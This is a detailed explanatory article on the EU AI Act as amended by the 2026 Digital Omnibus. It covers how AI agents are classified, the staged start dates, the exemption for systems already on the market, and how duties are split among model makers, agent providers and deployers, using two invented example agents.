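# The EU AI Act from April 2025: when its rules apply and what they require of AI agents

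## What the AI Act covers and where AI agents fall in it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it is dated 13 June 2024 in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, have since amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Among other changes, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

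The Act has no chapter on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Anyone who sells or uses an agent in the EU has to work out which of the Act's general rules apply to it.

### A product-safety law with four levels of risk

The Act borrows its methods from EU laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, and national authorities police what is on the market. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the lawmakers combined outright bans with a similar pre-sale check, called a conformity assessment. How strictly the Act treats a system depends largely on its intended purpose. This means the use stated in the instructions, technical documents and advertising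 of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The same software can therefore fall into different classes depending on what its provider sells it for.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels:

- Banned. The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with effect from December 2026, "nudification" apps.
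- High-risk. These systems either fall under existing product-safety laws, which Annex I lists, or serve a sensitive use in one of the eight areas of Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Their providers face the heaviest duties.
- Subject to transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at material that a machine made.
- Free of specific duties. Most AI systems belong here.

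The Commission's drawing of the levels as a pyramid is slightly misleading, because duties from different levels can apply to the same system. For example, a high-risk system that chats with people must also meet the transparency rules. Even at the bottom level, Article 4, in its Omnibus wording, requires every provider and every deployer (an organisation using an AI system in its work) to take measures that support the AI literacy of their staff.

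General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which lawmakers added late in the negotiations. These models can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products; examples include the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers, lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content as the basic duties of model providers. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. The Act presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations).

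### Whom the Act reaches and what it exempts

The Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers deployers located in the EU and any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. The Act applies to importers, distributors and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product as well.

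The rule on output closes a loophole that the lawmakers describe on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page. Suppose a German employer hires a recruitment agency on another continent, and the agency runs a ranking agent on its own servers and emails back a shortlist. Nobody has sold or used the agent in the EU, but the Act applies because the shortlist is used to decide who gets an interview in Germany. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. Both wordings cover the shortlist, but they may not both cover an agent that posts on websites or writes to strangers, since its output can easily turn up in the EU without anybody having planned it.

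The Act's exemptions are narrow. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an agent sold to both an army and a bank is still covered when the bank uses it. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before release. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can try an unfinished agent on a simulated inbox without falling under the Act, but it cannot count on the exemption if it tests the agent on real job applicants. A private person using an agent to plan a holiday has no deployer duties, but the company that supplied the agent still has its own duties.

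Open-source systems are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or come under the bans or the transparency rules. The transparency rules cover systems that interact with people or generate content, so an open-source agent will often gain little from the exemption. The Act also exempts foreign public authorities that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement under agreements with adequate safeguards.

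The Omnibus did not change these exemptions, as the side-by-side comparison of the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. It did change how the Act treats AI inside products that have their own safety rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in aircraft and cars, and the same is now true of machinery. Other laws, including data protection and consumer law, still apply alongside the Act, and member states may keep rules that better protect workers when employers use AI.

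### What makes software an agent

AI agents have no legal definition, so they have to be described by what they do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) use five features in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order. It calls external tools. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes something outside itself, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. It also looks at the results and adjusts its plan. They consider tool use the main difference between an agent and a bare language model.

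Agents have these features to different degrees. Some ask for confirmation before every action, while others run for hours unattended. Nannini and colleagues count both as agents, which seems right for legal purposes because a customer can often switch the same product from one setting to the other.

Two invented products illustrate the rules. Agent A is a recruitment agent. It reads CVs, ranks the applicants for a vacancy and books interviews in the recruiter's calendar. The firm that sells it has 60 staff and a yearly turnover of €12 million, and gets the general-purpose model it runs on from another company. Assuming no large group owns the firm, it is a medium-sized enterprise under the EU's definition (fewer than 250 staff and, on the turnover test, at most €50 million).

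Agent B is a general assistant that operates a computer. It reads the screen, clicks, types, and does whatever its user asks, such as working on a spreadsheet, booking travel, or answering email. The company that sells it also trained the model inside it and has a turnover of €20 billion.

### Testing the agents against Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that sentence into seven elements, one of which is optional. Both agents run on computers, so they meet the first element, "machine-based".

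The Act requires less autonomy than the word suggests. Its phrase is "varying levels of autonomy", which the European Commission reads as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system that waits for typed input and then produces an output nobody specified exactly has enough autonomy. Agent B would meet this requirement even if its user had to approve every click.

The optional element is adaptiveness after release, meaning a system's ability to learn and change its behaviour in use. Nannini and colleagues think an agent's memory and its adjustment to feedback fit this element. This is debatable, because the Commission has self-learning in mind and an agent can consult stored notes while its underlying model stays the same. But the Act only provides that a system "may" adapt, so an agent can meet the definition without this element.

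An AI system must also have objectives, which can be explicit or implicit. Agents have explicit ones, such as filling a vacancy or booking a flight. The European Commission distinguishes these internal objectives from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. An agent's objectives can quickly diverge from that purpose. For example, a user may ask Agent B to sort job applications, although its provider sells it as a general office assistant. That request alone does not change the provider's stated purpose, which is the starting point for determining the risk class.

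Inference is the element of the definition that mainly separates AI systems from other software. A system must infer from its input how to produce its output, so software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. The Commission's examples of excluded software include database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. Its distinction is not always convincing. Early medical expert systems, which apply knowledge that doctors have written down, count as AI, while a classical chess program that searches through moves does not. Agents A and B clearly count as AI because each contains a model that learned from data. A product sold as an "agent" that only follows a fixed script (if an invoice arrives, save it to this folder) would probably not qualify.

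The next element is outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In the guidelines' hiring example, a suggested candidate is a recommendation if people evaluate it and a decision if the system applies it automatically. Agent A makes a recommendation if a recruiter reviews its ranking first, and a decision if it sends interview invitations to the top ten on its own.

Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Commission counts digital spaces, data flows and other software as virtual environments, so adding a calendar entry or changing a spreadsheet meets this condition.

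Both agents are therefore AI systems, as is almost any agent built on a language model. But an email spam filter is also an AI system, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements apart from Article 4 on AI literacy. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. They open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Claude was clearly acting as an agent, but running a small shop is not among the sensitive uses in Annex III.

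### One product, two regulated objects

The model inside an agent becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. As Nannini and colleagues point out, when an agent is on the market, the Act therefore regulates the general-purpose model under Chapter V and, separately, the agent as a whole under the rules for AI systems. For Agent A, the model's maker is responsible for the model and the 60-person firm is responsible for the recruitment agent. For Agent B, one company has both sets of duties. They remain separate because, under the Act's definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is a "downstream provider" even when the model it builds on is its own.

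It is harder to say where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, traces most official definitions back to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the review, successive versions added to the ambiguity, making it difficult to tell who has which duty and whether a given modification concerns the model or the system around it.

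Agent A's firm could run into this. Connecting the agent to a new calendar changes the system, while training the model further on old hiring decisions changes the model and possibly the behaviour of the whole agent. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system don't help here, because they expressly exclude the difference between systems and general-purpose models from their scope.

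### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its AI Act Service Desk, states that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission loosely describes an agent as something that takes in input from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment. That description would also fit a thermostat, so the definition in Article 3(1) is needed to determine what counts as an AI system.

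In the same answer, the Commission says which rules matter most. For agents as systems, these are the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, the transparency duties and, where they apply, the high-risk requirements. For the underlying models, the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate a model as one with systemic risk. It says its regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage". The page already gives the high-risk dates from the Omnibus, so this caveat was still there after the 2026 revision of the Act.

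Few researchers dispute that the Act covers agents, but they disagree about whether its rules suit them. Nannini and colleagues see the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice, which spares lawmakers from rewriting definitions each time the technology changes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break the Act's assumptions: that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. How well these assumptions hold depends on the product. They hold reasonably well for Agent A, which has one job and affects a known group of people, but much less well for Agent B, which can be reading a recipe in the morning and a medical file in the afternoon.

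### How much weight each document carries

Companies checking an agent will meet several kinds of official text, and these differ a great deal in legal force.

| Document | Legal force | What it does for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and annexes of the Act | Binding in every member state | Set the duties themselves |
| Recitals of the Act | Create no duties | Help courts interpret the articles |
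| Commission guidelines | Not binding | Show how the Commission reads the law |
| Harmonised standards | Voluntary | Give a presumption that a system meets the matching requirement |
| Codes of practice | Voluntary, with no presumption of conformity | Help a provider show how it complies |
| Service Desk answers | Not binding | Give informal orientation |

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A company that follows the guidelines could still lose in court, though it would have a reasonable argument.

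Harmonised standards and codes of practice have different legal effects. If Agent A's firm follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that the firm meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following a code of practice gives no such presumption, as lawmakers confirm in the Omnibus. Model providers may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance once authorities have assessed it as adequate, so the code on general-purpose models is useful to Agent B's company.

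The standards would be the most useful of these texts for high-risk agents, but they are late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their August 2025 deadline and then aimed for the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had found no guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, specifically on agents or their use of tools. They advised providers to work from the Act's requirements, the draft standards and their own judgement.

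## Which rules apply on which date

The Act's rules start to apply in stages, so what the Act requires of an agent on a given day depends on each rule's start date and on when the agent, or the model inside it, first went on sale.

### What applied in April 2025

In April 2025 only the Act's first two chapters applied, as they had since 2 February 2025. They contain the definitions, the duty on AI literacy and the bans (eight at the time). The chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, so for six months a company could use a banned practice without risking a fine under the Act. The law firm CMS (2026) is therefore slightly too early in calling the bans and the literacy rules enforceable from 2 February.

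The rules for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025. Most of the Act, including the transparency duties and the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products were due a year after that. Agent A is a recruitment tool, which puts it in an Annex III area, so in April 2025 its firm could expect to have sixteen months left to prepare.

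### The dates after the Omnibus

The dates below follow the amended Act, based on the changes published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and the timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Many guides written before July 2026 give an outdated start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk rules.

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for an agent |
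|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; penalties, except fines on model providers | Agent B's company has duties for every model it releases from this date. Agent A's firm buys its model in, so the duties fall on its supplier. |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, with later high-risk dates and a milder duty on AI literacy | Agent A's firm no longer has to meet the high-risk rules by 2 August 2026. |
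| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties; fines on model providers | Agents that deal with people must make clear that they are machines. A new agent that generates content must mark it from its first day on sale. |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans; the marking duty for older systems | An agent that generates content and was on sale before 2 August 2026 must now mark its output too. |
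| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | If an agent still runs on such a model, the model's maker must now comply. |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Agent A must comply if it first goes on sale on or after this date, or if its firm significantly redesigns it from then on. |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I | An agent that works as a safety component of a medical device or a lift must comply. |
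| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | A version of Agent A made for town halls must comply, even if its design has stayed the same since 2027. |

The date by which a model must comply depends on when that model was released. Suppose Agent B's company released one model in June 2025 and its successor in October 2025. The company has until 2 August 2027 to make the June model comply, but the October model had to comply from its release. The same assistant may have run on both models, so the agent's launch date doesn't determine which deadline applies to its model.

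The postponement also covers only some of the rules for high-risk systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, notes that it is limited to Chapter III and does not affect other duties, notably the transparency duties. Within that chapter, the amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3, which cover the classification of systems, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Some duties for high-risk systems, such as reporting serious incidents, are in other chapters and kept the general date of 2 August 2026. They probably have no practical effect yet, because Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions.

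The transparency duties don't depend on Article 6, so they started on time. Agent A's firm therefore got sixteen more months for its risk management and documentation, but it still had to tell applicants from the original date that they are dealing with a machine.

### How the high-risk dates moved

Under the original timetable, technical standards were supposed to be ready before the high-risk rules applied. A standard turns a general requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into something an engineer can test. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a first deadline of April 2025. They missed it and later missed the August deadline too. According to the Parliament's research service, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

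Public authorities were also late. Member states were slow to name the national bodies that enforce the Act and the outside bodies that check certain products. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus did not postpone that deadline, but the guidelines were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

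The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) tied the starting dates to when this support would be ready. Earlier that year, the Commission had collected complaints about the EU's digital rules. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring and 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey.

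The proposed mechanism had three steps:

1. The Commission would decide that enough support was available. Harmonised standards could count, and so could common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines.
2. The rules for Annex III uses would start six months after that decision, and the rules for AI in Annex I products twelve months after it.
3. If the decision came too late or never came, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

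If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 November 2026, for example, Agent A's firm would have had to comply from 1 May 2027. If it had done so on 1 September 2027, the six months would have ended after the latest date, 2 December 2027, so the firm would have had to comply from 2 December.

This would normally have given companies the standards before the duties applied. But a firm could not have known its deadline until six months beforehand. The Commission would also have had a lot of control over the date, because its own guidelines could count as support.

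On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed instead on fixed dates, which companies can plan around. They chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the high-risk rules cannot start earlier than they would have under that proposal, and may well start later.

On other points, the lawmakers relaxed the rules less than the Commission had proposed. They gave providers of older systems four months, rather than six, to start marking generated content. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty on AI literacy with a task for itself and the member states, but the lawmakers kept a weaker version of the duty. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, also describes the ban on apps for making sexualised deepfakes as an addition to the Commission's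 plan.

The Omnibus began as part of a larger package that would also change EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing. According to White & Case, lawmakers separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026. After the deal, the Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. (A timeline by the Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal records both votes in June.) The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July.

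The EU published the text on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues called this "the very last minute". If the text had come out two weeks later, the rules would have started to apply on the original date, and firms that had relied on the delay would have been unprepared.

### The case for the delay

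The Commission's main argument was that without standards, guidance or working authorities, companies and public bodies would pay much more to comply. It also said innovation would slow down. The Parliament and the Council adopted this reasoning in recital 40 of the Omnibus, stating that keeping the original date was not justified given the likely rise in costs. In its press release on the June vote, the Parliament said the changes would help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions.

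Companies affected by the high-risk rules welcomed the delay. They include banks, because credit scoring is a high-risk use. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports the banks' reaction and notes that they would still have to tell customers about their chatbots from August.

The lack of standards is a strong reason for the delay, because a small firm like Agent A's can't easily work out on its own how much testing is enough and could spend a lot on a method that the eventual standard contradicts. The lack of outside checking bodies is a weaker reason in its case. Recital 43 of the Omnibus indicates that, among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve such bodies, so a recruitment agent would not have had to wait for one.

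The European Commission estimated that its proposal could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. That estimate covers the whole proposal, including simpler paperwork for smaller companies, so it does not measure the savings from the delay alone. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept for the dates, since a shorter delay was an obvious option and the Commission's own mechanism allowed for one.

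### The case against the delay

In a news report, Köver described the deal as a softening of the Act, with weaker duties for industry that would start considerably later, but did not argue the point at length. Under the new timetable, someone whom a ranking agent places at the bottom of a list in early 2027 will not be protected by the Act's rules on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping, which would have applied under the old one. Laws on data protection and discrimination still apply, but they don't require a provider to test an agent in the same way before selling it.

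The Commission expected the Act's impact on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the proposal did not change the requirements or which systems they cover. But the Commission overlooked the people whom these systems judge before the requirements apply.

The delay also widens an existing exemption. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems that were on the market before the starting date. Moving that date from August 2026 to December 2027 extends the exemption to another sixteen months of new products, many of which could stay exempt for years. This seems a more serious problem than the delay itself, which is temporary.

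Other critics think the Act asks too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself time. (She puts the delay for Annex III at seventeen months, but it is sixteen.) White & Case welcome the extra time but agree that it "does not materially reduce the work required". If the requirements are too heavy, they will be just as heavy in December 2027, which is a reason to change them but not to keep the old deadline.

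Some delay was probably unavoidable by the summer of 2026. The length of the delay is harder to defend, and fixed dates do not guarantee that the support will be ready. Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have it in place "in due time", but the Omnibus does not move the dates if the Commission fails to do so. For instance, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release. If it publishes on that date, Agent A's firm will have three months to apply the guidance.

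### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111(2) of the Act, as amended, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses an exempt agent benefits too.

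According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system. If the provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the starting date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A system can also qualify if somebody put it into service before that date, for example a company that built an agent for its own use.

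The exemption has limits:

- The bans apply to every system, whatever its age.
- Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.
- AI in the EU's own large databases for borders and policing has a separate timetable.

It is less clear whether the transparency duties apply to older high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts these systems from the whole Act apart from the bans. But Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), another law-firm briefing, says that the core transparency duties apply to all systems within their scope, whenever they first went on sale. This reading is more sensible. The Omnibus gives older systems that generate content a separate grace period for marking, which ended on 2 December 2026, and lawmakers would hardly have set that deadline if age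 alone exempted systems from the duty. There is also no obvious reason why a high-risk agent should be allowed to hide that it is a machine when a less risky one is not.

### Agent A on either side of the date

Assume that Agent A is high-risk, as its work in recruitment suggests, and that its firm sells it to private employers.

If the first customer starts using Agent A in October 2027, it is on the market before 2 December 2027. The firm can keep selling the same design after that date without a conformity assessment or the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The exemption also covers new customers, even those who sign up years after the deadline. For private customers, it has no end date.

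If the firm makes its first sale in January 2028, it has to meet all the high-risk requirements before that sale. It would need to do most of the work in 2027, when some of the standards and guidance may still be missing.

The two agents could be identical and pose the same risks to the applicants they rank, yet whether the Act's main protections apply depends on a three-month difference in timing. The firm therefore has a good reason to find one customer before December 2027, even if the product is not quite ready. A demonstration or an internal trial would probably not be enough, because the firm has to supply the agent for use or distribution on the EU market. Recital 39 also requires the first sale to be lawful. A firm that rushed out an agent in breach of the bans, or perhaps of other laws such as data protection, might not qualify for the exemption.

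The deadline also depends on the intended customers. If the October 2027 version is intended for public authorities, for example because the firm advertises it to town halls, both the firm and those town halls have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether this deadline applies if the firm advertises only to private employers and a town hall buys the agent anyway. The wording refers to systems "intended to be used" by public authorities, which suggests that the provider's stated purpose decides, but a cautious town hall would plan to comply by August 2030.

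### Why frequent redesign can end the exemption

The exemption suits a machine that stays much the same for ten years after it leaves the factory. An agent is usually an online service that its provider may change every few weeks. From 2 December 2027, any of those changes could bring Agent A under the high-risk rules.

The Act does not define a "significant change" in design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the term for a later change that requires a new conformity assessment. Recital 39 of the Omnibus is stricter in requiring the design to remain "unchanged", but it also states that a significant change triggers the full rules. Small repairs should not trigger them, because Article 111(2) refers to significant changes and recitals create no duties.

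Suppose that in February 2028 Agent A's firm fixes an error in the calendar. This hardly affects how the agent treats applicants, so the firm should keep its exemption. In May the firm lets the agent reject the lowest-ranked candidates without asking a recruiter. This changes what the agent does and the risk to applicants, so the firm should expect to lose the exemption. It would then have to comply fully, including by completing the conformity assessment it had avoided.

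Replacing the underlying model is the hardest case. If the supplier of Agent A's model withdraws the old version, the firm has to switch even if it doesn't want to change its product. A new model could rank the same applicants differently and make different mistakes, which suggests a significant change, but the firm might argue that the agent still has the same purpose, tools and limits. Its main evidence either way would be tests that compare the two models on the same applications.

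The idea of a "unit" also fits online services badly. A manufacturer can redesign its new machines and leave the old ones in use unchanged, but when Agent A's firm updates the copy on its servers, every customer loses the old design at once. The firm could keep an unchanged version running for existing customers and sell a fully compliant one alongside it, but it would have to maintain both, and it could still have to change the old version if the old model were withdrawn.

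A firm can redesign its system before 2 December 2027 and keep the exemption, provided that the new version is also on the market by then. Agent A's firm would be sensible to finish any large changes in November 2027 and keep a dated record of the design it was selling on 1 December. Relying on the exemption for long would mean holding back improvements, including ones that make the ranking fairer, so a firm that expects to keep developing its agent should prepare for the high-risk rules anyway.

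## Who answers for an agent: model maker, agent provider and deployer

An agent usually involves several companies. One trains the model, another builds the agent around it, others supply hosting or tools such as a calendar, and a customer uses the finished agent. The Act gives each company a role with its own duties, and one company can hold several roles.

### Finding the responsible company

Articles 3 and 25 together give a test with six steps:

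1. Separate the model from the agent, because the Act regulates them separately.
2. Find out who developed the general-purpose model and put it on the EU market. That company is the model provider.
3. Find out whose name or trademark the agent carried when it first went on sale or into use. That company is the agent's provider, even if a contractor wrote the code or the agent is free.
4. Find out who uses the agent in its work. That organisation is the deployer.
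5. If the agent is high-risk, or somebody now uses it for a high-risk purpose, check whether another company has taken over as provider under Article 25(1).
6. If the agent is high-risk, list everyone else who supplies a part of it. They don't answer for the whole agent, but they owe its provider information and help.

| Role | Agent A (recruitment) | Agent B (general assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Agent B's company |
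| Provider of the agent | The 60-person firm | Agent B's company |
| Deployer | The employer that ranks applicants with it | A business whose staff use it; a private user has no role |
| Suppliers of parts | The model's maker, the cloud host, the calendar service | No written agreements needed unless the agent is high-risk |

If the provider is outside the EU, an importer may bring the agent in, and distributors may resell it. For high-risk systems, importers and distributors must check that the provider has met its obligations, but they aren't responsible for the design.

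The first four steps already matter because the transparency duties depend on the same roles. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the last two steps apply only once the high-risk rules do.

### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*).

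A company can become the provider of an AI system by putting its own name on it. Suppose a payroll software company sells another firm's Agent A under its own logo. The payroll company becomes the provider, even though it hasn't changed the code. The two companies may agree by contract that the other firm keeps the provider's duties, which would be sensible because the payroll company knows little about how the agent works.

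A deployer can become a system's provider by making a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

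The outcome is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. It depends largely on which changes the vendor covered in its original assessment. A broad assessment takes the vendor more work but reduces the risk to its customers, so an employer buying Agent A should ask which settings the vendor has assessed.

The third way is to give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This requires no technical change, so it is the easiest to trigger by accident.

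### Setting Agent B to screen job applicants

Suppose a haulage company with 300 employees buys Agent B for office work. Its HR department then instructs the agent to open the applications inbox every morning, compare each CV with the job description and list the ten best candidates in a spreadsheet.

Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system it licenses, and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The same would apply to the haulage company, even though it doesn't sell its agent, because the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The haulage company would be both provider and deployer, and would have to document and assess an agent whose inner workings it has never seen.

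This result holds only if Agent B is not already high-risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues report, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If Agent B's company advertises help with shortlisting while its terms forbid use in recruitment, Agent B is probably high-risk from the start. Its company would then have the provider's duties, and the haulage company would be an ordinary deployer. A buyer should therefore keep copies of the advertising and terms from the day of purchase.

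HR staff might use Agent B only casually, to summarise a CV or put the candidates' degrees and experience in a table. Schnurr leaves open whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. He raises the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to write sample solutions and then grade by hand.

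The definition of intended purpose doesn't settle this, because it refers to what a provider states in its instructions and advertising, and a company using an agent in-house may write neither. An authority would probably look at the company's prompts, templates and internal rules. On that approach, the haulage company's standing instruction gives the agent a high-risk purpose, because it determines whom the recruiter sees first. Asking the agent to summarise a CV that the recruiter reads anyway probably doesn't. In its Omnibus proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

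### What the original provider must hand over

When another company takes over as provider, the original provider loses that status for the system in question but must help its successor. The Act required close cooperation from the beginning, without much detail. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, adds three specific duties where they are relevant:

- to supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system meets a high-risk provider's obligations;
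- to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- to give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that officials in the Parliament wanted stricter rules that would extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches.

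The original provider doesn't have to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. (Read literally, this exception switches off the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. But the wording goes on to mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so lawmakers probably meant to lift only those.)

If Agent B's company has consistently ruled out using it for recruitment, the haulage company takes on all the provider's duties and has no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. In practice it would have to stop screening applicants with Agent B and buy a product like Agent A. That seems fair to a company that ignored a clear restriction, but much less fair to one that overlooked a sentence deep in the terms of service.

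Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't settle where such a restriction must appear, or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The Act also doesn't appear to require the new provider to notify the original one. Agent B's company might therefore learn of the screening only when the haulage company asks for its test results.

### Contracts with suppliers of models and tools

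Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the third parties whose models, tools, services, components or processes it uses. The agreements must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name. Agent A's firm will need agreements with its model supplier, its cloud host and the calendar service. The firm would be wise to ask for advance notice of model changes, results of relevant tests and a contact for urgent faults.

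Tools, services, processes and components that a third party makes public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless they are general-purpose models. If Agent A extracts text from CVs with an open-source PDF library, its firm needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain the library. But the firm does need one with the maker of any open-source general-purpose model that Agent A runs on, even though the maker may not know that the firm exists. Most free web services are not exempt either, because they don't come with an open-source licence.

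Unlike the duty to help a new provider, this duty has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it on. A supplier could also rule out high-risk use in its terms, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted such use.

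There is a strong practical argument for this, because a firm cannot sign a contract with a company it cannot identify. But Article 25(4) contains no such limit, and under the proposal Agent A's firm would depend on whatever its direct suppliers chose to pass on. Suppliers would benefit most. The think tank behind the paper, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), names Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that supported or contributed to the project, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content.

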